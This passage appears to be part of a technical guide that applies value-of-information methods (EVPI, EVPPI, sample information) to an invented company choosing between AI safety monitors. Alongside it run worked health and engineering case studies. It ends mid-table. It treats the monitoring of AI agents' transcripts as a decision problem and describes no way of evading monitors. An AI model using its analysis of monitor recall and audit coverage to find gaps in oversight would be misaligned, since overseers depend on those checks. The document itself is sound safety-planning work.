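Four inputs with two values each can combine in only 16 ways, so the company could list them all and weight each by its probability. Simulation becomes necessary when inputs can take any value in a range. Analysts then choose distributions that rule out impossible values. A Beta distribution keeps a rate between 0% and 100%, so the recall of OpenAI's most urgent alerts could come from the Beta(75, 20) that its test results imply. For costs, which can't be negative and are sometimes very large, analysts often use a gamma or lognormal distribution. If *m* is the best guess (the median) and the analyst is 95% sure that it is right to within a factor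 of *F*, the lognormal has

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln F}{1.96}, \qquad \text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The earlier estimate of harm per catch was uncertain by a factor of 14, so *σ* is about 1.35, which is why the mean was two and a half times the best guess.

When small harms are common and large ones are rare, the simulation should vary the average harm to reflect what the company doesn't know about it, but leave out the luck of individual cases, because no research could reveal in advance which failures will be expensive. For the welds that Di Francesco and colleagues studied, an analyst would draw a value for the uncertain share of failures that are major and use it to calculate the average cost of a failure. Drawing the cost of a single failure instead would overstate the uncertainty.

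### Drawing linked inputs together

Some inputs depend on each other because they come from the same data. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use a four-parameter curve to relate air pollution to strokes. Drawing each parameter separately would produce curves that fit the evidence badly, so they use a sample of whole curves, each fitted to a slightly different but plausible version of the evidence.

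A company with ten confirmed alerts can do something similar. In each row, it draws the monitor's recall and an average number of alerts consistent with the ten it saw, then divides that average by the recall to get the number of bad transcripts. This keeps every row compatible with the company's records.

Analysts often have no data on how inputs are linked, so they treat them as independent. That is also an assumption, and it can greatly affect the result. In the example, if a catch can be worth $100,000 only when 20 transcripts are bad, B's lead over C shrinks from $57,600 a month to $9,000.

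### Why best guesses can mislead

Putting one best guess for each input into the formula is quicker than simulating, but can lead to a different decision. Hatswell and colleagues compared the two approaches on a published model of a cell implant for damaged knee cartilage. The implant cost £25,961 per QALY gained with best guesses and £20,684 when averaged over 250,000 draws. A payer with a limit of £25,000 would reject the implant on the first figure and accept it on the second.

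One cause of such gaps is that the best guess for a skewed cost can be far below its average. If the inputs are independent, using the average for every input fixes this for the monitor formula.

An input's average isn't enough to calculate the expected result when the result depends on the input nonlinearly. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 5% chance of flagging each of an incident's first 20 transcripts had a 64% chance of stopping the incident. Suppose the company thinks the chance of flagging each transcript is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The average is still 5%, but the monitor stops either no incidents or 88% of them, which averages to 44%. An analyst who used the 5% would overstate the benefit by almost half.

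### How many draws are enough

Repeating a simulation with new draws gives a slightly different answer. This variation, called Monte Carlo error, shrinks as the number of draws grows. Analysts usually make between 1,000 and 10,000 draws without checking whether that is enough. Hatswell and colleagues ran the knee model 20 more times to measure this error. After 1,000 draws, all 20 estimates were within £500 of the reference figure, but only 12 were within £250. By 10,000 draws, all 20 were within £250.

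They recommend calculating a 95% interval for the difference in average net benefit between two options and adding draws until the interval excludes zero. In the knee model, with a QALY valued at £20,000, 500 draws gave the implant a net benefit of −£120 relative to the alternative, with an interval from −£687 to £447. After 1,000 draws the estimate was −£426 and the interval ran from −£825 to −£27, so they would stop there. An analyst who checks after every batch should run somewhat more draws, because each extra check is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck. Yaesoubi's *How Many Monte Carlo Samples Are Needed for Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Analyses?* gives a formula for the number of draws needed to reach a required accuracy.

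The closer two options are, the more draws it takes to separate them. In the monitor example, the difference between B and C has a standard deviation of about $217,000 across draws, so 1,000 draws would estimate their $57,600 gap to within about $13,000. In the version with linked inputs, where the gap is $9,000, it would take about 4,100 draws for a typical interval to exclude zero. If the gap were zero, no number of draws would separate the options, but the company would lose nothing by choosing either.

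A simulation can miss rare disasters entirely. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the harm per catch is $20 million, a simulation with 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of never including it, and the results would then look stable but be badly wrong. It is safer to simulate the disaster separately and weight its results by one in a thousand.

### The value of perfect information

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the average gain from learning every uncertain number before choosing:

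$$\text{EVPI} = E\Big[\max_d \text{NB}(d,\theta)\Big] - \max_d E\Big[\text{NB}(d,\theta)\Big]$$

Here *d* is a configuration, *θ* stands for all the uncertain inputs, NB is net benefit and *E* is the average over the draws. The two terms differ only in whether the company chooses *d* after learning *θ* or before.

In *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations*, Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016) point out that EVPI takes almost no extra computing once the simulation is done. For the first term, the analyst averages the largest net benefit from each row of the table. The second term is the largest of the column averages, which the analyst already has.

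EVPI can't be negative. Suppose B has the highest column average. The largest entry in each row is at least as large as B's, so the average of the largest entries can't be lower than B's average. EVPI is zero only if B is best, or tied for best, in every row that can occur.

In the example, the best configuration depends only on the expected harm a perfect monitor would avert in a month. The cost of a review and C's recall affect only how much the company gains, so each row of this table averages over them.

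| Expected monthly harm | Probability | Best option | Its net benefit | Net benefit of B | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.4 | A | $0 | −$40,000 | $40,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.5 | B | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $2 million | 0.1 | C | $1,400,000 | $950,000 | $450,000 |
| **Average** | | | **$165,000** | **$104,000** | **$61,000** |

With perfect information, the company would gain $165,000 a month on average. Choosing B without it yields $104,000, so EVPI, the most that any study of these inputs could be worth, is $61,000 a month.

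The 40% of cases in which the company would do better with no monitor contribute $16,000 of the $61,000, and the 10% in which it would do better with C contribute the other $45,000. The second mistake is less likely but accounts for almost three-quarters of the total because it is so much more expensive.

Heath and colleagues warn that the probability of being the best option can greatly overstate or understate what is at stake, so C's 10% chance of being best is not enough reason to ignore it. The probability overstates the stakes when the options are nearly equal. If each of two monitors had a 50% chance of being better than the other by $1,000 a month, the choice would be as uncertain as possible, yet perfect information would be worth only $500 a month.

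EVPI also depends on whether a range describes uncertainty about an average or known variation between catches. The $61,000 assumes that the average catch is worth either $10,000 or $100,000 and that research could show which. Suppose instead the company already knows that one catch in five is worth $100,000 and the rest $10,000, so the average is known to be $28,000. B would still be worth $104,000, but EVPI would fall to $43,500 because there would be less to learn. In the version with linked inputs, EVPI would rise to $110,000, mainly because the $2 million case would be twice as likely.

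Estimating EVPI takes more draws than identifying the best option. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of $61,000 would be uncertain by about $11,000 either way. *Innovation in unruptured intracranial aneurysm coiling*, a study of devices for treating bulges in the brain's arteries, used a simulation of 7,000 draws and repeated it 100 times to put an interval around each result, including EVPI.

### Acceptability curves

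Health economists often summarise a simulation with an acceptability curve. For each option, it plots the share of draws in which that option has the highest net benefit, over a range of prices for a QALY. Readers who disagree about the price can each read the curve at the price they accept.

For monitors, the horizontal axis could be the harm averted per catch, with the other inputs left uncertain:

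| Harm averted per catch | A is best | B is best | C is best | Highest average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% | B |
| $28,000 | 50% | 25% | 25% | B |
| $100,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | C |

At $28,000, A is twice as likely to be best as either B or C, but B is the right choice. Compared with having no monitor, B loses $22,000 if two transcripts a month are bad but gains $230,000 if 20 are. Someone who picked the option with the highest curve would give up $104,000 a month on average. To prevent this mistake, analysts often add an acceptability frontier, which shows only the option with the highest average at each price, along with its probability of being best.

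### When the company fears large losses

The EVPI formula assumes that the company is risk neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average payoff. This is reasonable for a large lab that makes many such decisions, since its good and bad luck tends to cancel out. It is not reasonable for a small firm that could go bankrupt after one month costing $2 million.

Without risk neutrality, Poh and Horvitz define EVPI as the price *ρ* at which the company would be equally content to buy the information or go without:

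$$E\Big[\max_d u\big(x(d,\theta)-\rho\big)\Big] = \max_d E\Big[u\big(x(d,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the money the company ends up with, and *u* is its utility function, which describes how much it values each sum. If *u* is a straight line, *ρ* equals the difference in average net benefit. Otherwise the analyst usually has to find *ρ* by trial and error.

There is a shortcut for some utility functions. The certain equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the company would find just as good. If adding a dollar to every outcome always raises the certain equivalent by exactly a dollar, EVPI is the certain equivalent with free perfect information minus the certain equivalent without it. Exponential utility has this property. With *L* for the company's total loss and *R* for its tolerance of risk, the equivalent sure loss is

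$$R\,\ln E\big[e^{L/R}\big]$$

*L* has to include the harm that the monitor fails to avert. A risk-neutral company can leave that harm out because it doesn't affect the ranking of its options, but a company that fears large losses has to consider how bad its worst months would be.

Suppose a perfect monitor would avert all the harm and *R* is $500,000, meaning the company would just about accept a coin toss between gaining $500,000 and losing $250,000. Having no monitor would then be as bad as a sure loss of $945,000 a month, B as bad as losing $332,000 and C as bad as losing $312,000. C becomes the best choice because it does more to limit the $2 million case. The value of perfect information rises from $61,000 to about $96,500 a month. Greater caution doesn't always make information more valuable, though, because a company cautious enough to choose C whatever a study found would gain nothing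 from the study.

### Breathing support in ambulances

A British study of an emergency treatment for acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen, shows how these methods work in practice. Ambulance crews normally give these patients oxygen through an ordinary mask. Hospitals already used continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), which pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs through a tight-fitting mask. The question was whether ambulance crews should start CPAP on the way to hospital.

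The researchers first ran a small pilot trial in the West Midlands. *Prehospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure* (Fuller, Keating and colleagues, 2021) reports that 12 of the 42 patients assigned to CPAP died within 30 days, against nine of the 35 given standard oxygen. Two fewer deaths in the CPAP group would have reversed the comparison. The data were consistent with anything from CPAP cutting the odds of death by 60% to more than tripling them.

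Fuller and colleagues put this evidence into an economic model in which each patient either died within 30 days or survived for an average of 2.67 years, at a quality of life of 0.6. The risk of death with standard oxygen came from a Beta(9, 26) distribution, which matches the nine deaths and 26 survivors in the trial. Hospital costs had gamma distributions. The effect of CPAP on deaths had a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, so no draw could give a risk below 0% or above 100%. They made 10,000 draws and judged from a plot of the average against the number of draws that the results had settled. They had no data on correlations between the inputs, so they didn't model any.

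With each QALY valued at £20,000, standard oxygen had a net benefit of £8,598 per patient and CPAP £7,715. CPAP was £351 cheaper because more patients died in the model and so needed no further care. On the acceptability curve, CPAP was best in slightly more than half of the draws below about £5,000 per QALY, where saving money counts for more than saving lives. At £20,000, standard oxygen was best in 67%.

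The researchers repeated the analysis with pooled results from earlier trials, which strongly favoured CPAP. Many of those trials took place where doctors rode in the ambulance or advised the crew remotely.

| Evidence on deaths | Better option | Advantage per patient | Share of draws in which it was best | EVPI per patient | EVPI for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot trial | Standard oxygen | £883 | 67% | £300 | £16.5 million |
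| Pooled trials | CPAP | £1,612 | 94% | £67.60 | £3.72 million |

Nearly all the EVPI came from uncertainty about CPAP's effect on deaths. Thokala, Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effectiveness of out-of-hospital continuous positive airway pressure for acute respiratory failure*, concluded that the analysis supported a large trial to measure that effect, provided that the trial was feasible and could plausibly find one.

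In the full report, many of the same researchers decided that it failed both conditions and recommended against the trial. The pilot had recruited 77 patients instead of the planned 120. Paramedics found it hard to tell who might benefit, and almost a fifth of the CPAP group refused or couldn't tolerate the mask. Of the 21 patients who died, 14 either had no respiratory condition or had treatment limits that ruled out intensive care. The median journey to hospital was only 13 minutes, which left little time for starting CPAP earlier to make a difference.

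A high EVPI is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify a study, since it assumes that research can deliver the answer. The researchers' reasons also cast doubt on the £16.5 million estimate. Their model gave substantial weight to large effects that they later called implausible. If they thought CPAP was very unlikely to save many lives in ambulances, they should have used a narrower distribution for its effect, which would probably have lowered the EVPI.

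The two analyses also leave out the uncertainty about which set of trials to believe. An analyst who gave the two analyses equal weight would favour CPAP by about £365 per patient. Perfect information would then be worth about £625 per patient, or £34 million in total, far more than in either analysis alone. A lab that runs one analysis on staged attacks and another on recorded incidents would have the same problem if the two favoured different monitors.

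### From one decision to everyone it affects

The £16.5 million is the value per patient multiplied by everyone whose treatment the answer could improve. The researchers assumed 11,000 eligible patients a year in England and Wales for five years, and £300 × 11,000 × 5 is £16.5 million. More generally,

$$\text{total EVPI} = \text{EVPI per case} \times \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{N_t}{(1+i)^t}$$

where *N<sub>t</sub>* is the number of cases in year *t*, *T* is the number of years for which the decision lasts, and *i* is the discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. Fuller and colleagues list a rate of 3.5% among their assumptions, but their total matches the sum without discounting. With it, the total would be about £15.4 million. Jackson and colleagues recommend trying several values for the number of people affected, because this number is itself uncertain.

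For the company with the monitors, $61,000 a month is about six cents per transcript. If the answer stayed useful for a year, perfect information would be worth $732,000 before discounting. This holds only if the unknowns stay the same from month to month. If the number of bad transcripts jumped between two and 20 at random every month, learning this month's number would not help predict the next month's.

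If 20 similar companies were each choosing between A, B and C, and the same unknown values applied to all of them, perfect information would be worth $1.22 million a month to the group. A $1 million study would then be worth funding jointly even if its results were useful for only one month, though no single company would pay for it. A vendor or a government institute could fund such a study and share the results.

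How widely a measurement applies depends on the input being measured. A careful measurement of C's recall on a common kind of attack might be useful to all 20 companies. The base rate is more specific to each company because it depends on the company's agents, tasks and review rules, as Transluce's very different rates for two sets of coding sessions suggest. If each company had its own unknown base rate, the total value of perfect information could be just as large, but the group would need 20 measurements.

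## Finding which unknown numbers could change the choice

In the invented example of a company choosing between monitors A, B and C, learning every uncertain input would be worth $61,000 a month to the company. But no single study could reveal them all. Timesheets, for example, show what a review costs but not how much misbehaviour there is. The company therefore needs to work out separately what learning each unknown number would be worth.

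The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the average gain from learning one uncertain number, or one group of them, exactly before choosing. With *φ* for the inputs the company would learn and *ψ* for the rest,

$$\text{EVPPI}(\varphi) = E_{\varphi}\Big[\max_d E_{\psi|\varphi}\big[\text{NB}(d,\varphi,\psi)\big]\Big] - \max_d E\big[\text{NB}(d,\varphi,\psi)\big]$$

The inner average is over *ψ*, which the company still doesn't know after learning *φ*. The company computes this average for each configuration and picks the best. The outer average is over *φ*, because the company has to decide whether *φ* is worth learning before it knows the value. The last term is what the company can expect if it chooses now.

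EVPPI never exceeds the value of learning everything. A real study, which measures *φ* with some error, is worth at most the EVPPI.

### One input at a time

The table gives the expected monthly net benefit of each monitor after the company learns one input, with the best option in bold.

| What the company learns | Chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catch averts $10,000 | 80% | $0 | **$5,000** | −$112,000 |
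| A catch averts $100,000 | 20% | $0 | $500,000 | **$680,000** |
| 2 transcripts a month are bad | 50% | **$0** | −$22,000 | −$155,200 |
| 20 transcripts a month are bad | 50% | $0 | $230,000 | **$248,000** |
| C's recall is 60% | 50% | $0 | **$104,000** | −$15,200 |
| C's recall is 100% | 50% | $0 | $104,000 | **$108,000** |
| A review costs $25 | 50% | $0 | **$124,000** | $96,400 |
| A review costs $75 | 50% | $0 | **$84,000** | −$3,600 |

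Take the first row. With an average of 11 bad transcripts at $10,000 each, a perfect monitor would avert $110,000 of harm. B averts half of that and costs $50,000, which leaves $5,000. C averts 80% and costs $200,000, so it loses $112,000. If a catch averts $100,000 instead, the company should switch to C and expect $680,000. Learning the harm per catch is therefore worth

$$0.8 \times 5{,}000 + 0.2 \times 680{,}000 - 104{,}000 = \$36{,}000$$

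a month, where $104,000 is what B yields without the information.

If the company learns the base rate, it will abandon B either way. It will run no monitor if two transcripts a month are bad, which is worth $0, and C if 20 are bad, which is worth $248,000. The average is $124,000, which is $20,000 more than the company expects from B, so learning the base rate is worth $20,000 a month.

Learning C's recall is worth only $2,000. If the recall is 60%, the company keeps B, and if it is 100%, the company gains $4,000 by switching to C. C overtakes B only when its recall exceeds about 98.7%, so learning the recall would be worth nothing if the two possible values were 62% and 98%, which have the same average as 60% and 100%.

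B's value ranges from $84,000 to $124,000 depending on the cost of a review, but B is the best choice at both ends, so the EVPPI is zero. With the other inputs at their averages, the cost would have to fall below $2 or rise above $180 to change the choice. The company might want timesheets for its budget, but they wouldn't help it choose a monitor.

### Inputs that matter together

The value of learning two numbers together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If the company learns both C's recall and the cost of a review, it will switch to C in one of the four possible cases, when recall is 100% and a review costs $25. C is then worth $158,000 and B $124,000, so switching gains $34,000. This case has a probability of one in four, so learning both numbers is worth $8,500, while their separate values add up to $2,000.

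| Inputs learned | Sum of separate values | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per catch and base rate | $56,000 | $61,000 |
| Base rate and C's recall | $22,000 | $43,500 |
| Harm per catch and review cost | $36,000 | $42,000 |
| Harm per catch and C's recall | $38,000 | $40,000 |
| Base rate and review cost | $20,000 | $23,000 |
| C's recall and review cost | $2,000 | $8,500 |

Harm and base rate together account for the whole $61,000, because once the company knows both, no value it considers possible for the other two inputs would change its choice.

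The most surprising pair is the base rate and C's recall. If the company already knew that 20 transcripts a month were bad, learning C's recall would be worth $47,000 a month. If it knew that only two were bad, learning the recall would be worth nothing, because C would be too expensive even if it caught both. Learning the base rate and C's recall together is worth more than learning the harm per catch, even though the harm per catch has the highest separate value and C's recall may not seem worth measuring on its own. One study could inform both numbers if, for example, people read a random sample of transcripts and ran C on the same sample.

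Learning two numbers can also be worth less than the sum of their separate values. In the version of the example where a catch can avert $100,000 only if 20 transcripts are bad, learning the harm per catch is worth $95,000 a month and learning the base rate is worth $83,000, but learning both is worth only $110,000. Learning either number gives the company some information about the other, so it would be paying twice for some of the same information.

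An analyst should therefore group the inputs by the study that could measure them and calculate one value for each group. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* does this for a model of remote care. One group, for example, covers hospital admissions and emergency visits, and another covers patients' quality of life.

### Calculating it for larger models

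The worked example took a shortcut by putting the average of each input the company would not learn straight into the formula. Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, set out when this is valid. The net benefit has to be a sum of products, as it is for the monitors, and the averaged inputs have to be independent of each other and of those the company would learn. The version with linked inputs fails the independence condition. Learning that 20 transcripts are bad raises the average harm per catch from $28,000 to $46,000, and the analyst has to use the higher figure. For models with curved relationships, Madan and colleagues describe approximations that replace the curve with a simpler function.

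When no shortcut applies, the direct method is a simulation inside a simulation:

1. Draw a value for the input of interest.
2. Hold it fixed, draw the other inputs many times, and average the net benefit of each configuration.
3. Record the largest of these averages.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times and average the recorded figures.
5. Subtract the highest expected net benefit without the information.

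Heath and colleagues cite advice to use about 10,000 draws at each level, which means 100 million runs of the model. That many runs is manageable for the monitor formula but not for a model that takes a second per run.

Too few inner draws also bias the answer upward. Each inner average contains some random error, and the method picks the largest average, which tends to be one with a favourable error. With only one inner draw, the method treats the company as if it had learned everything, and would value learning the review cost at about $61,000 a month when the correct answer is zero.

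Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, shows that with equal numbers of inner and outer draws, halving the error can take 16 times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Goda's alternative starts from an estimate with very few inner draws and adds a series of corrections, each for the effect of using more. Choosing at random which corrections to calculate removes the bias without requiring an infinite number of them.

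A different approach avoids the inner simulation altogether. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, showed that an analyst can get the inner averages from the table of draws that a probabilistic sensitivity analysis has already produced:

1. For each configuration, fit a flexible curve that predicts net benefit from the input of interest.
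2. Read off the curve's value for every row of the table.
3. Average the largest of these fitted values in each row.
4. Subtract the largest of the configurations' average fitted values.

This works because the other inputs vary from row to row and scatter the net benefits around the curve. The curve runs through the middle of the scatter, so its height at each value of the input estimates the expected net benefit there. If an input has only two values, two averages replace the curve. To value C's recall, the analyst would split the rows into those where it is 60% and those where it is 100%, then average each monitor's net benefit within each group.

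Strong and colleagues tested the regression method on a hypothetical choice between two drugs with 19 uncertain inputs. Perfect information about how many patients respond to each drug was worth £248. With 10,000 model runs (1,000 outer draws with ten inner draws each), nested simulation overestimated this value by an average of £131. Regression on 10,000 ordinary draws gave £235, with a standard error of about £16 and a bias of less than £2. It took under a second, and nested simulation would have needed about ten million runs to do as well.

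The curve has to allow for inputs that multiply each other. The simplest version of the method adds up a separate curve for each input. For harm and base rate, this would give the company an estimate of $84,400 a month instead of $61,000. That estimate is impossible because it exceeds the value of learning everything. Strong and colleagues' software can fit the inputs jointly, but the number of coefficients grows fast. With five coefficients for one input, four inputs need 625 and six need 15,625, more than the 10,000 draws available to estimate them.

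For larger groups, they recommend Gaussian process regression, which assumes that similar inputs give similar net benefits and doesn't require listing the interactions between inputs. It took about three minutes in their example. Computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of draws, so doubling the draws takes about eight times as long. Heath and colleagues made the method faster by reducing the inputs to two dimensions and using techniques from spatial statistics.

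Analysts can do all of this with existing software. Heath and colleagues' method is in BCEA, a free package for the statistical language R. Jackson and colleagues developed another R package, voi. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, voi by default uses curves for up to four inputs and Gaussian processes for five or more. Jackson and colleagues warn that no regression method is reliable everywhere and suggest comparing several. In their example, they needed more than 5,000 draws for a group of four inputs.

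### Why other sensitivity measures give a different ranking

Analysts more often show uncertainty with a tornado chart. They set one input to a low and then a high value, draw a bar for the resulting change in the model's output, and stack the bars with the longest on top. Others calculate how much of the output's variance would disappear, on average, if they learned each input. Both methods rank inputs by their effect on the result. For monitor B, they give:

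| Input | Range of B's expected value | Share of variance in B's value | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per catch | $5,000 to $500,000 | 48% | $36,000 |
| Base rate | −$22,000 to $230,000 | 19% | $20,000 |
| Review cost | $84,000 to $124,000 | 0.5% | $0 |
| C's recall | No change | 0% | $2,000 |

The other 32% or so of the variance arises because harm and base rate are multiplied together. The review cost ranks above C's recall on both conventional measures because C's recall doesn't affect B's value. But only C's recall could change which monitor the company chooses.

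A chart of C's value would also be misleading because it would make the review cost look decisive. That cost moves C from a gain of $96,400 to a loss of $3,600, but the company would choose B in both cases.

It helps to chart the difference between two options instead. As the review cost varies, C's advantage over B runs from −$87,600 to −$27,600. That bar never reaches zero, so the review cost alone can't reverse their ranking. The bar for C's recall runs from −$119,200 to $4,000 and just crosses zero, so recall alone could. The chart still doesn't show how likely each value is, and it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. With several options, the company would need a chart for each pair.

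An auditor who has to publish an estimate of how much harm B averts should use the variance ranking, but the company choosing a monitor should not. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, show that the expected fall in variance is itself an EVPPI when the decision is what estimate to report and the loss is the squared error.

Sometimes the same unknown number matters most to both the estimate and the decision. Jackson and colleagues' guide considers a policy that would halve air pollution from transport and is worth adopting if it prevents at least 500 strokes a year. The share of pollution that comes from transport mattered most in both respects. The value of learning that share was equivalent to preventing 14 strokes a year, compared with five for the relationship between pollution and strokes and less than one for the background level of pollution. The value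 of learning all the unknown numbers was equivalent to preventing 31.

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia*, Cromwell, Gaudet and colleagues (2016) found that screening cost about 20,600 Canadian dollars per year of life gained. This estimate changed considerably with the price of the test and the incidence of cancer. But at a spending limit of $50,000 per year of life gained, most inputs had an expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) of zero, and learning the exact cost of the test was worth at most 48 cents per woman.

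The ranking changed when they counted quality of life as well. Screening then did slightly more harm than good on average, although the result was very uncertain. The most valuable unknown to resolve became the quality of life of women with an undetected precancerous lesion, and resolving it was worth $475 per woman. The value of measuring an input therefore depends on what the decision-maker counts as a benefit. A lab that starts to count harm to outsiders may also need to measure something new.

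### More testing for a weld inspector

Di Francesco and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide how much more to test an automated inspector. The inspector, a neural network, classified 246 X-ray images of welds. It passed 72 of the 77 sound welds and raised false alarms on the other five. It wrongly passed two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 with porosity. It correctly identified all 60 with lack of penetration, a defect in which the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint.

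They turned these counts into probability distributions by adding one to the count for each possible answer, just as a Beta(1, 1) prior does when there are only two answers. They then calculated the expected cost of inspection, repairs and failures per image:

| True state of the weld | Inspector reads every image | Network alone | Network, with inspector checking serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
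| Sound | £350 | £93 | **£44** |
| Cracked | **£1,350** | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | **£850** | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | **£3,350** | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The mixed arrangement is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound, assuming that all types of defect are equally common. This break-even point falls to 82.4% if all the defects are porosity and rises to 87.2% if they are all cracks, which cost more to miss.

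Further testing was worth most for lack of penetration, the only defect on which the network had a perfect score. The network got all 60 test images right, but under the analysis's assumptions its estimated miss rate still averages one in 64. Because a failure costs £97,500 on average, that rate adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per image. If the network never missed this defect, its expected cost would be about £3,000 per image, and it would be a better choice than the inspector. The better choice changes at a miss rate of roughly one in 270, and 60 images are too few to establish whether the true rate is above or below that.

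Di Francesco and colleagues put the value of perfect testing at up to £5,107 per 100 images of welds with lack of penetration. It was worth nothing for sound welds, even though the network's false-alarm rate was uncertain, because the mixed arrangement would remain cheapest whatever the tests showed. They conclude that testing should go where it would most help the decision, which is not necessarily where the model is most uncertain.

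The principle holds, but the £5,107 figure is probably too high. Recalculating from the published inputs gives about £3,300 if every failure has the average cost, and about £5,100 if each draw also includes the random cost of one particular failure. The published figure therefore seems to include the benefit of knowing in advance which failures will be expensive, which testing the network could not reveal.

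It also treats each type of weld as a separate choice, but a project has to pick a method before anyone knows which welds are defective. Suppose the three defects are equally common and the project is at the 84.5% break-even point. Knowing the network's error rates would then be worth about £40 per weld, by a rough calculation from the same inputs. Weighting the separate values by how common each type is would give only about £3. If 99% of welds were sound, knowing the error rates would be worth almost nothing, because the mixed arrangement would clearly be better. So the value of testing a detector depends on the base rate, as it does for monitor C.

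### Alert thresholds for heart patients

Medical researchers have recently started calculating these values for risk scores, which doctors compare to a threshold, much as a company does with a monitor's scores.

Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on patients outside the United States and wanted to know whether to test it further before American doctors used it. They started with 500 American patients, 43 of whom had died. At a 2% risk threshold, the model flagged 41 of the 43 but also 310 of the 457 survivors. Doctors could treat only the flagged patients more aggressively, or everyone, or no one.

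Beta distributions described the death rate, the model's recall and its false-positive rate. At the 2% threshold, knowing all three exactly was worth 0.00125 true positives per patient. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so this is equivalent to correctly identifying about 1,000 more patients a year as likely to die, with no increase in false alarms. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, knowing them exactly had no value.

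At a 2% threshold, doctors accept 49 unnecessary treatments to reach one patient who would die, so treating everyone is almost as good as using the model. The published distributions imply a net benefit of 0.0690 for treating everyone and 0.0692 for the model, and a small change in the model's recall could make treating everyone the better choice. At a 10% threshold, treating everyone would do more harm than good, and the model is clearly better.

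The same distributions can also show which of the three numbers matters. Learning the model's recall alone would be worth about 0.0012, nearly the whole amount. The recall estimate is based on only 43 deaths, while the false-positive rate is based on 457 survivors and is already precise enough. Tests of safety monitors often have the same imbalance, because real incidents are much rarer than harmless transcripts.

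Training a better model can have a very different value from testing an existing one. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, estimated the value of training using data from the same heart-attack trial. They fitted a model to 1,000 patients and compared it with an ideal model that used the correct relationship between the same predictors and the risk of death. At a 2% threshold, the fitted model improved on treating everyone by 0.0006 true positives per patient, and the ideal model by 0.0011. Better training data could therefore almost double the benefit. The potential gain was positive at every threshold up to 85%, including those at which the later study found no value in further testing. The gain nearly disappeared when they fitted the model to all 40,830 patients in the trial.

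They resampled the patients 1,000 times and fitted a new model each time to represent what the correct relationship might be. They advise caution with machine-learning models, which have many more adjustable parameters and may not meet the method's assumptions. A company could refit a small activation probe 1,000 times, but retraining a language-model reviewer that often would be far too expensive.

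## Deciding whether to measure before deploying

Learning the base rate exactly would be worth $20,000 a month to the company choosing between monitors A, B and C. An audit would give only an estimate, so it would be worth less. The company has to decide whether a particular audit is worth its price and which monitor, if any, to run in the meantime.

### What one study is worth

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the average gain from carrying out a particular finite study before choosing. With *X* for the data the study would produce,

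$$\text{EVSI} = E_X\Big[\max_d E_{\theta|X}\big[\text{NB}(d,\theta)\big]\Big] - \max_d E_\theta\big[\text{NB}(d,\theta)\big]$$

Nobody has the data yet, so the analyst simulates it:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input.
2. Simulate the data that the study would produce if those values were true.
3. Update the probabilities in the light of that data, and choose the configuration with the highest expected net benefit.
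4. Repeat many times and average the expected net benefit of the choices.
5. Subtract the expected net benefit of the best choice without the study.

The study is worth doing if its value over the period of use exceeds its cost:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{EVSI per month} \times \text{months of use} - \text{cost of the study}$$

Health economists call this the expected net benefit of sampling, and they choose the size of study that makes it largest.

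Step 3 can be slow in a large model. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes a shortcut that resembles the regression method for perfect information. The analyst simulates one dataset for each row of the table of draws, reduces it to one or two numbers, and fits a curve that predicts net benefit from those numbers. In a cancer trial, the numbers are how many patients died and the total time researchers followed them. For an audit, the number of bad transcripts found would be enough.

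Engineers have started to apply the same test. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found only three earlier studies that tried to measure the benefit of collecting data on buildings' energy systems, and none that established whether the data was worth its cost. In the paper's own examples, smart meters, occupancy monitors and ground thermal tests were all worth paying for.

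### An audit of old transcripts

Suppose the company has no monitor yet but has kept its old transcripts. It can run C's reviewer over a random sample of them and have people check the flags. This audit costs $20,000 per 100,000 transcripts, half for computing and half for checking about 200 false alarms. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented. For simplicity, we assume C's recall is exactly 80%.

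Consider an audit of 200,000 transcripts. If two in a million are bad, the sample contains 0.4 bad transcripts on average and C flags 0.32 of them. If 20 in a million are bad, C flags 3.2 on average. The chance of finding exactly *k* when the average is *λ* comes from the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

| Bad transcripts found | Chance if 2 a month are bad | Chance if 20 a month are bad | Probability of 20 after this result | Best choice | Monthly gain over B |
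|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 4.1% | 5.3% | A | $8,600 |
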